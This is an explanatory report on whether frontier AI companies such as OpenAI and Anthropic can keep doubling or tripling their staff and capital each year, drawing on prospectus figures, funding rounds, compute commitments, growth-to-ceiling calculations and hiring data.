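# Can frontier AI companies keep doubling or tripling their staff and capital every year?

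## The question and the quantities in it

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. For most purposes there are five: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta's AI division; and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. In recent years the better-documented of these firms have roughly doubled their staff each year and doubled or tripled the capital they have raised. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170 percent more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

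Frontier AI companies can't keep doubling or tripling their staff and capital every year forever, because the world has a finite number of engineers and a finite amount of money, but it is hard to say when their growth will slow. If they kept growing at their 2025 rates, they would exhaust one pool of money after another between 2027 and 2033. Some well-known forecasts have advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, arriving in the same years, so it is unclear whether the AI or the slowdown will come first.

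Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, called AI timelines, often extend a measured trend, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete. But the companies produced that trend while multiplying their inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), they keep improving the technology by scaling up labor and compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs the models. If ability rose at its past rate partly because compute tripled every year, then extending the trend to 2030 assumes that compute will keep tripling until then. A forecaster who doubts that companies will have the money for this has a reason to predict slower progress.

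That inference could be wrong. Better algorithms might make up for slower spending, or AI systems might do the work of the researchers a company could not hire. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) also describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute makes better AI. Such a loop can keep growth going longer than outside money alone could, but a slowdown at any point in it would slow the rest.

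### Independent companies and laboratories inside larger firms

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from customers, investors and lenders. "Independent" companies can be publicly listed. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have another source of money, their parent companies' profits. Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* gives annual revenue of about $471 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $241 billion for Meta. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. A parent company that large can pay for an AI lab out of its other businesses, and the lab's budget then depends on how much profit the parent's managers are willing to give up. xAI joined this group when it became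 part of SpaceX.

Even so, a parent company's profits only delay the need for outside capital. Meta is now trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

Laboratories inside larger firms are also harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the industry, estimated DeepMind's compute in 2025 at between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* explains that the range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's *AI companies* acknowledges a similar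 problem with staff numbers, since OpenAI's headcount includes many people in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Figures for capital and revenue therefore come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Since October 2026, the best of them have come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

### How money moves through such a company

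Some customers pay according to how many tokens (short fragments of words, code or pictures) the model processes for them, and others pay a fixed monthly subscription, as Hindustan Times explains. Investors buy shares or convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can swap for shares, and lenders make ordinary loans.

Frontier AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating costs of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, an account of the amended prospectus. The rest covered staff and everything else, including some non-cash charges such as pay in shares. Compute was an even larger share of OpenAI's expenses in 2022, before ChatGPT had brought in much money. OpenAI's projected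 expenses that year were $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other things, according to Epoch AI's records.

AI companies use compute to serve customers and to do research and training. The cost of serving customers rises with sales, which help to pay for it. Research and training are a bet on models that do not exist yet, and the money for them has to come from profit on existing products or from investors. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which draws on press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Anthropic's prospectus has since shown that the estimate was a little low. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Press reports did not separate Anthropic's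 staff costs from its other expenses. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did publish the split when they listed in January 2026, and based on those accounts, staff make up roughly 15 and 23 percent of their expenses, respectively.

Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The two developers rent it, so the upfront cost of chips, buildings and power equipment, called capital expenditure or capex, falls largely on hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center operators, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To reserve capacity, the developers sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing in future years, often whether or not they use it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute. About $70 billion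 of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Some of the AI companies' suppliers also invest in them. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to put $5 billion into Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing. Part of the investment thus returns to the investor as payment for computing. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud companies' business would exist without their own investments.

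### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Capital raised, capital spent, revenue and annualized revenue are all in dollars, and news reports often set them side by side. For Anthropic, they differ by as much as a factor of fifteen. The figures below come from CNN Chile and Ehsan, both drawing on the amended prospectus, except for capital spent, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Quantity | What it counts | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
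|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | All money received so far from investors and lenders, spent or not | $141.1 billion (September 30) |
| Capital spent | The part of that money no longer on hand | About $9 billion (September 30) |
| Revenue | Sales over a stated period | $33.2 billion (January to September) |
| Annualized revenue | Recent sales scaled up to a year | About $81 billion (October 31) |

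Capital raised is a running total. Epoch AI records sales of shares by employees and early investors separately from new funding, because the company gets nothing from them. Anthropic's stock market listing included both kinds of sale. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a plan for the company to sell about 801 million new shares and for existing holders to sell another 24 million and keep the proceeds from theirs. Companies also don't always receive the investments that are announced. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as new data centers came into use, but Epoch AI now lists the deal as probably canceled or on hold.

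Anthropic has raised far more capital than it has used. At the end of September it still held $131.9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, with $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Its total spending was far larger than the $9 billion difference, but revenue from customers covered most of it. Capital raised is therefore a very poor measure of what AI development has consumed at Anthropic. With a reserve this large, spending could also keep growing for a while after investors stopped contributing, though the company's signed commitments are several times larger than the reserve.

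Net loss is another poor guide to spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months, but $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The right to swap those notes for Anthropic's shares became more valuable as the company did, and under accounting rules that increase counts as a loss even though no cash left the company. The operating loss, which is the cost of running the business minus revenue, was about $1.3 billion.

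OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company's platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the share that the cloud company passes on. You and Bye note that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The effect can be large. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion, but a later report put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from an investor analysis that tried to add back the cloud partners' share.

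Annualized revenue, or run rate, scales a recent stretch of sales up to a year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, which gives the $81 billion in the table. Revenue in the July to September quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion, and recorded revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. All three numbers are correct, but they differ because sales were rising so fast that the latest month was far above the past year's monthly average. Even a company whose sales triple each year at a steady pace will have a run rate about 1.65 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

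A run rate is useful for spotting a change of direction early, but it is an unreliable measure of how much money has come in. It also reflects anything unusual about the month it is based on. Anthropic cautions that holidays can move the figure and that it can include revenue from customers later found to have broken the company's rules. Such customers accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

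### Compound growth and the years to a ceiling

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Percentage increases are easy to mistake for growth factors. Anthropic's headcount rose 170 percent, which is a growth factor of 2.7, and its revenue rose about 1,200 percent over the same twelve months, which is a factor of 13. The factor also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* draws on forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would multiply the electrical capacity of their data centers by 2.5 to 3 during 2026. That works out to a factor of about four in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

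Suppose a quantity starts at x and multiplies by g each year. After T years it has reached x × g^T. Setting that equal to a ceiling K and taking logarithms gives the time until the ceiling:

T = ln(K/x) / ln(g)

If a library with 100 books and shelf space for 10,000 doubles its collection every year, it fills its shelves in ln(100)/ln(2), or about 6.6 years. If it triples its collection every year, it fills them in about 4.2 years. Ten times as much shelf space would give the doubling library only 3.3 more years and the tripling one only 2.1. Rough estimates of a ceiling can therefore still be useful, because an error of a factor of ten in K moves the date by only two or three years. A ceiling can also seem remote until shortly before it matters, since the doubling library's shelves are still three quarters empty two years before they fill.

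Capital raised is a running total, so to double it in a year, a company must raise as much as it did in its whole previous history, and to triple it, twice as much. Tripling Anthropic's September 2026 total within a year would take $282 billion of new money. When the company filed its prospectus in October, its stock market listing was expected to raise at most $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times, little more than a third of that amount.

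You and Bye apply the same reasoning to revenue. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion. World output is about $118 trillion a year, so if their revenue tripled every year, it would equal current world output in ln(1,124)/ln(3), or about 6.4 years. You and Bye round this to six and use it to argue that within about six years, either the growth slows or AI has dramatically reshaped the economy. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

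The formula assumes that g and K stay constant, which is not quite true of either. If the ceiling grows by a factor h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) − ln(h), which increases T only slightly when the ceiling grows slowly. For example, shelves that expand by 5 percent a year give the doubling library another six months. The assumption about g matters more. Growth usually slows well before a quantity reaches its ceiling, as easy customers run out and investors become wary, and most of the world's wealth was never available to AI companies. So when K is a true ceiling, T is closer to a latest possible date than to a prediction.

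## The extrapolation that put limits between 2027 and 2033, and how it has held up

A researcher published the extrapolation that produced the dates 2027 and 2033 in September 2025. He fitted growth factors to the staff and capital of frontier AI companies, extended them to the dates of several well-known AI forecasts, and compared the results with the amount of money in the world. In the fourteen months since, OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money at least as fast as he projected. But he assumed that the companies need roughly as much capital as they raise, and Anthropic's prospectus shows that this was wrong for Anthropic.

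### The data and the projections

The researcher took some staff numbers from company statements and press reports, such as the news during OpenAI's 2023 boardroom dispute that more than 700 of its 770 employees had threatened to leave. Most came from market research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ. These firms don't fully explain their methods, which can include surveys and collecting LinkedIn profiles. Some of their estimates had a year but no day, and his choice of day could change a growth factor by as much as 0.4.

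Capital was easier to measure because companies announce most of their funding rounds and each round has a date. He left out Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, whose parent companies don't publish how much funding they provide.

| Quantity | September 2025 | Growth factor | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 7,400 | 2.0 | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
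| Anthropic staff | 2,300 | 2.4 | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
| DeepMind staff | 6,700 | 1.4 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| OpenAI capital | $62 billion | 2.2 | $280 billion | $3 trillion | $34 trillion |
| Anthropic capital | $30 billion | 3.5 | $270 billion | $12 trillion | $520 trillion |
| xAI capital | $22 billion | 3.3 | $230 billion | $8 trillion | $310 trillion |

He took the dates from other people's work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company announces artificial general intelligence in July 2027. Epoch AI had used 2030 as the target date of an investigation, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI in July 2033. He also extended the trends to July 2047, because AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by then. On those trends, OpenAI would then have 32 billion employees and Anthropic 600 billion,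 many times the number of people alive, so if advanced AI takes until 2047, the companies' staff growth will have slowed long before.

The staff projections for 2033 are large but possible. Walmart employs 2.1 million people and Amazon 1.56 million, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each be about as big as today's largest private employers. Together with DeepMind, they would employ about two thirds as many people as the whole US technology industry. The researcher expected shortages of people with particular skills, but he saw no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

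His staff figures are less certain than they look in the table. Since the end of 2023, the market research firms' estimates for OpenAI have been about twice those in press reports. When he redid the projection with Epoch AI's data, which rely on press reports, OpenAI's growth factor fell to 1.7 and Anthropic's rose to 3. OpenAI would then have 180,000 employees in 2033, a tenth of the original projection, and Anthropic would have 9.4 million.

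On these trends, the companies would run out of capital to raise before they ran out of people to hire. By July 2027 the three companies in the capital projection would have raised a total of $780 billion, about 65 percent of the $1.2 trillion that US venture capital funds manage, and they would pass the full $1.2 trillion before the end of that year. By July 2030 they would have raised $23 trillion, which is more than all the world's sovereign wealth funds hold ($14.3 trillion) and more than a third of either the US bond market ($58.2 trillion) or the US stock market ($62.2 trillion). By July 2033 the total would be about $860 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world (about $500 trillion). The companies would also need more new capital in a single year than the world economy produces.

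Venture capital is a weak limit, because companies that outgrow it can raise money from bond buyers, foreign governments or the stock market, as the frontier AI companies had already started to do in 2025. World wealth is a firm limit, but AI companies can't reach most of it, so a realistic ceiling lies somewhere between the two. The researcher did not try to estimate that ceiling, and he called his own projections reckless.

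He thought it plausible that frontier AI companies would run into significant economic limits before July 2033, but he did not think the public data could show whether they would. He did not predict what would happen if the money ran out. Growth might slow, AI investment might collapse across the industry, or some companies might fail while others survived.

To keep their capital growing at its current rate, the companies would need AI to create enough new wealth to pay for itself, and he found their own forecasts discouraging. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year, which would have taken it to $1.4 trillion in 2029, but OpenAI projected only $100 billion to $125 billion for that year. He concluded that either the companies would have to earn more than they projected, or their capital growth would soon have to slow.

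### The ceiling matters less than the growth factor

Because nobody knows how much of the world's wealth AI companies could get, the projection might seem useless. But the date depends only weakly on the ceiling. Anthropic had raised about $30 billion by September 2025, and $500 trillion is about 16,700 times as much. With a growth factor of 3.5, the time to get there is

T = ln(16,667) / ln(3.5) ≈ 9.72 / 1.25 ≈ 7.8 years,

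which ends in the middle of 2033. If AI companies could get only a tenth of the world's wealth, the date would come forward by ln(10)/ln(3.5), or about 1.8 years, to 2031. If they could get only a hundredth, it would come forward to late 2029.

The growth factor matters much more. If Anthropic's capital grew 2.2 times a year, as OpenAI's did, it would take 12.3 years to reach $500 trillion, and at 1.5 times a year it would take 24. The table shows how many years $30 billion would take to reach each of three ceilings.

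| Growth factor | $5 trillion | $50 trillion | $500 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 2.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| 1.5 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 24.0 |

If the ceiling was overestimated tenfold, the limit would arrive earlier than projected, by about as much as a growth factor of 2.75 instead of 3.5 would delay it. An error of that size in the growth factor is easy to make because Anthropic had held only a modest number of funding rounds by 2025, so a single large one could change the whole trend.

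Slower growth postpones the ceiling, but a forecast that depends on fast growth would still be wrong. If Anthropic's growth factor dropped to 2 in 2028, for example, the company would not approach the limits of world wealth until well into the 2030s, but the slowdown that matters to the forecaster would already have happened.

The sums also become implausible well before they reach any ceiling. Anthropic started from $30 billion and needed $75 billion of new money to reach 3.5 times that amount in the first year. At the same growth rate, it would need about $260 billion in the second year and about $920 billion in the third.

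### What the companies have raised since

Anthropic's capital has grown faster than the trend. Extending the 2025 figures gives about $80 billion for the end of June 2026, but Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the actual total at $141.1 billion. Nearly half came from the $65 billion Series H round, which valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The stock market listing in November 2026 then took the total past $200 billion, a level the trend would not have reached until spring 2027.

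Being ahead of the trend makes little difference to the final date. If Anthropic's capital kept growing 3.5-fold a year from its level after the listing, it would reach $500 trillion in early 2033, a few months sooner than in the original calculation. But growing 3.5-fold in the next year would take another $500 billion, about six times what the listing, the largest on record, raised.

How much OpenAI has raised depends on which promised investments are counted. Its funding rounds grew from $6.6 billion in October 2024 to $40 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion in "committed capital", which includes money the company has yet to receive. Amazon promised $50 billion of it, but $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a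 technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

OpenAI's next round was much smaller. The company sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then cut its target to at most $20 billion as investors sold AI shares, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By November the round had reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

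Adding both rounds to the $62 billion from 2025 gives about $199 billion, including Amazon's conditional $35 billion. The trend gives roughly $160 billion for November 2026, so OpenAI is well ahead of it with the conditional money and almost exactly on it without. To reach the projected $280 billion by July 2027, OpenAI would need about $80 billion more than investors have already promised. A successful listing in 2027 could raise that much, but the smaller round in November is a sign that investors have become harder to persuade.

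The third trend has ended. xAI raised a further $20 billion, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, whose stake was due to become SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That brought xAI's total to about $42 billion, close to the trend. SpaceX then raised $86 billion in its listing in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. But SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for AI.

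The staff projection for Anthropic has also been close. The trend gives about 5,700 employees for the end of September 2026, and the company had about 5,300.

So far the extrapolation has been about right or too low, and the first ceiling has mattered little. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, none of which is a US venture capital fund, put up $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Anthropic has also met the researcher's condition for continued growth, which was to earn more than it had projected. In 2025 its most optimistic projection for 2027 revenue was $34.5 billion, and it took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026.

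Fourteen months is a short test, though, and the sums in that period were still small enough for a few rich companies to supply. The test can't show whether investors will provide ten times as much.

### Money raised and money needed

The extrapolation treats capital raised as a measure of the capital that AI development needs. The researcher explicitly assumed that the companies spend most of their capital on improving AI and save little. If that is right, a company that can't raise more money will soon have to cut its spending.

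Other analysts thought the same way. A few months before Anthropic published its accounts, the market research firm PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion in capital without yet generating any cash overall.

Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of its capital at the end of June 2026, as thezvi points out, so it had used only about $9.4 billion in the six years since its founding.

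Anthropic has a lot of cash partly because it has just raised $65 billion, but the assumption was already wrong when the researcher made it. Anthropic's operations brought in about $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so by the end of 2025 it can't have used up much more than $13 billion, less than half of the $30 billion it had raised by September 2025.

Anthropic's cash position also held up over the summer. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and the company had $14.8 billion of unused credit, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026).

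Capital raised can also understate how much capital AI development needs, because the cloud companies that rent computers to Anthropic pay for the chips. A shortage of finance could therefore hurt Anthropic even when it has plenty of cash. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that it could lose some of its contracted computing capacity if its partners can't fund their chip purchases, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

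Anthropic's ability to cover its own costs is also recent and fairly fragile. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change mainly to $5 billion of computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

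OpenAI fits the researcher's assumption better because it is using up its capital. It had an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Even so, it said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September (Hindustan Times, 2026), equal to at least 70 percent of the about $184 billion investors had given or promised it by then.

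OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its numbers are less certain than Anthropic's. If Amazon's conditional $35 billion had not arrived by September, OpenAI would have received at most $149 billion and used up only about $19 billion in its whole history, which is less than it lost in the previous two quarters. So either some of the conditional money had already arrived, or the remaining $130 billion includes something other than investors' cash, such as borrowed money.

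If OpenAI kept losing $10.9 billion a quarter, $130 billion would last about three years. If its losses doubled every year, the money would last a little over a year and a half. So if OpenAI raised nothing more and its finances did not improve, it could run short of capital in 2028 or 2029, within the period the extrapolation covers.

All this weakens the argument for a limit by 2033. The projected $520 trillion for Anthropic is an estimate of what investors would provide if their enthusiasm kept growing at the same rate, and the company has needed far less than they gave it. The trend in capital raised may well end before 2033 without immediately affecting research.

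But the companies have a reason to save, since most of the payments under their compute commitments are still to come. About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall before the end of 2030, according to The Standard. Even with the proceeds of its listing, Anthropic has less than half of that in hand, and it must also cover staff and other costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments that the stated total leaves out, and thezvi expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has contracted for. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, more than five times what it has on its balance sheet.

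These commitments restore part of the argument, because a company whose revenue stopped growing would need hundreds of billions of dollars more from investors. But they are much smaller than the amounts in the extrapolation. Even if Anthropic paid for all its commitments through 2030 with investors' money, it would need about 4 percent of the $12 trillion the trend gives for that year. OpenAI's commitments come to about a quarter of its projected $3 trillion. Together the two companies owe about $1.2 trillion by the end of 2030, roughly the size of the US venture capital pool and a small fraction of the US stock market.

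## How fast staff numbers have grown and what limits hiring

Since the start of 2023, Anthropic has roughly tripled its staff each year and OpenAI has slightly more than doubled its own. Both now advertise mostly for jobs outside research, so the number of people developing new models has probably grown more slowly than total staff. Experienced researchers are already scarce. For other roles, the number of newcomers Anthropic can absorb in a year probably limits its hiring, and revenue may limit OpenAI's.

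### The counts

The best early figures come from The Information, which reported on a hiring boom at AI companies in late 2023. OpenAI's latest figure is from a March 2026 *Financial Times* report that cited two people with direct knowledge of the company's plans, as described in Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026). Anthropic's latest figure comes from its prospectus, and the figure for a year earlier is calculated from the 170 percent increase between the two. Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025) is the source of both the Google DeepMind estimate and the extrapolation to 2033. Cohere is a smaller developer of language models.

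| Company | Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Tax form, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (target) | about 8,000 | Tetley |
| Anthropic | January 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
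| Anthropic | September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from the 170 percent increase |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus, via thezvi |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | about 6,700 | Heninger |
| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 | The Information |
| Cohere | Late 2023 | 275 | The Information |

Anthropic's staff growth has slowed only a little. Its headcount more than tripled during 2023, then grew about 2.8-fold a year until September 2025 and 2.7-fold in the following year. OpenAI's growth factor between late 2023 and March 2026 was about 2.1.

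To reach 8,000 people by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have to add a net 3,500 people in a little over nine months, or about 12 a day. Its growth factor would still be 2.1, and it would be adding more people each day only because it is larger.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept to this plan. Gairola's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff and livestream viewers that it would "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because AI let each employee do more. The report that OpenAI would nearly double its staff came out two months later. Either OpenAI changed its plans or it had originally intended to hire even more people.

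DeepMind's staff has grown much more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, though half of Heninger's data points for it come from a single source. He found too few staff counts for Meta's AI division and xAI to fit a trend to either, but in 2025 both had fewer staff than the three companies he could measure.

All these figures are approximate. Epoch AI cautions that a staff count may already be months old when it is published. A company that doubles its staff in a year would be about 19 percent larger than a three-month-old count shows.

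### Why counts of OpenAI's staff disagree

Market research firms put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400 in September 2025, but six months later the *Financial Times* put it at only 4,500. Counts from these two kinds of source agreed until the end of 2023, and Heninger wrote that he did not know why they then diverged.

Part of the gap may come from who counts as an employee. For its press-based counts, Epoch AI tries to include only full-time, permanent staff, leaving out people such as part-time data contractors. A firm that collects LinkedIn profiles will find anyone who lists OpenAI as an employer, which could include contractors and former staff who haven't updated their profiles. OpenAI's fame after the release of ChatGPT may have made such errors more common.

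Matching profiles to companies can also produce counts that are far too low. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 employees for December 2025, probably because OpenAI OpCo is a legal entity that few people name on their profiles.

Heninger's figure of 2,300 Anthropic staff in September 2025, a market research estimate, is about 17 percent above the 1,960 that the company's prospectus implies. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had also warned against the higher estimates of OpenAI's staff. The press counts are therefore probably more accurate.

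Estimates of OpenAI's recent growth depend heavily on which staff count is used. Going from 770 people in late 2023 to 7,400 in September 2025 would be growth of about 3.4-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold from press counts. Over the company's whole history the difference is smaller (2.0-fold against 1.7-fold) because staff grew only about 1.4-fold a year between 2016 and early 2023, which lowers any trend fitted to the full period.

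For the same reason, the growth factor of 1.7 is too low for current growth. It implies about 3,650 employees in March 2026, well below the reported 4,500. A factor slightly above 2 fits OpenAI's recent growth better.

### How many of the new staff do research

Forecasters who use headcount to measure research effort need to know what the new hires do. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, categorizes the jobs that the leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest category was "go-to-market", meaning sales and related work.

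| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The sales category includes adoption roles, in which engineers help customers find uses for AI and connect it to the customers' systems. A separate count of 708 postings by Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put the sales share near 40 percent at both companies. The percentage evidently depends on how one sorts the jobs, but both counts show far more openings in sales than Epoch AI's study found in research.

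If hiring follows these shares, research staff must be growing more slowly than total staff. Let g be the growth factor of total headcount, s the share of researchers among existing staff, and r their share among the people added. The growth factor of research staff is then

1 + (r/s) × (g − 1).

If researchers made up a quarter of Anthropic's staff at the start of a year in which headcount grew 2.7-fold, and 12 percent of the people it added, research staff would have grown by a factor of 1 + (0.12/0.25) × 1.7, or about 1.8. With the same starting share, OpenAI's research staff would have grown by a factor of only 1.3 while its total headcount grew by 2.1. A smaller assumed starting share would give faster growth. Research staff can grow as fast as total headcount only if researchers' share of new hires is as large as their share of existing staff.

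The weak point in this calculation is that it relies on job postings. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a posting for a research engineer might produce one hire, ten or none. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which were 3 percent of its listings, so it had about 700 listings in all. It planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year. Each listing would have to lead to five hires on average, or OpenAI would have to post more.

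Each research advertisement may well lead to more hires than each sales advertisement. According to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracked 749 openings at OpenAI in August 2026, those listed longest were all for research and engineering. One for an alignment researcher had been open for two years, and another for a researcher in robustness and safety training for more than three. OpenAI might be unable to fill these jobs, or it might hire repeatedly through the same advertisement, in which case the 7 percent figure understates how many researchers it hires.

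The research category also leaves out some people whose work improves the models. For example, Anthropic was advertising for staff to build the simulated environments in which its models learn new skills, and some of those jobs may count as engineering rather than research.

DeepMind provides a rough check on the formula. Google's existing sales organization sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's staff includes few of the salespeople counted in the totals at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its growth factor of 1.4 falls within the range that the formula gives for those companies' research staff. One slower-growing company is not conclusive evidence, but research staff growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year seems more plausible than research staff tripling.

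### Google and Amazon at the same size

Google and Amazon both grew this fast when they were young. The staff numbers below come from their annual reports and letters to shareholders.

| Google, end of year | Staff | Growth factor | Amazon, end of year | Staff | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 284 | | 1996 | 158 | |
| 2002 | 682 | 2.4 | 1997 | 614 | 3.9 |
| 2003 | 1,628 | 2.4 | 1998 | 2,100 | 3.4 |
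| 2004 | 3,021 | 1.9 | 1999 | 7,600 | 3.6 |
| 2005 | 5,680 | 1.9 | 2000 | 9,000 | 1.2 |
| 2006 | 10,674 | 1.9 | 2001 | 7,800 | 0.9 |
| 2007 | 16,805 | 1.6 | 2002 | 7,500 | 1.0 |

Google more than doubled its staff each year for two years, then nearly doubled it each year for another three, reaching almost 11,000 people. Amazon more than tripled its staff three years in a row, reaching 7,600 people, but the tripling then stopped abruptly.

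Anthropic is growing faster than Google did at the same size. If it keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, it will pass 10,700 employees around June 2027. OpenAI would pass that size at about the same time if it meets its 2026 target and then keeps growing 2.1-fold a year. Beyond that size, both companies would still be doubling each year, which Google no longer came close to doing.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because Amazon stopped expanding its staff when the dot-com crash cut off its access to cheap capital, not because it ran out of people to hire. It laid off about 1,300 employees in early 2001. Google's case is less clear, because its staff growth had already slowed in 2007, before the financial crisis reached most of the economy. The crisis then nearly halted that growth.

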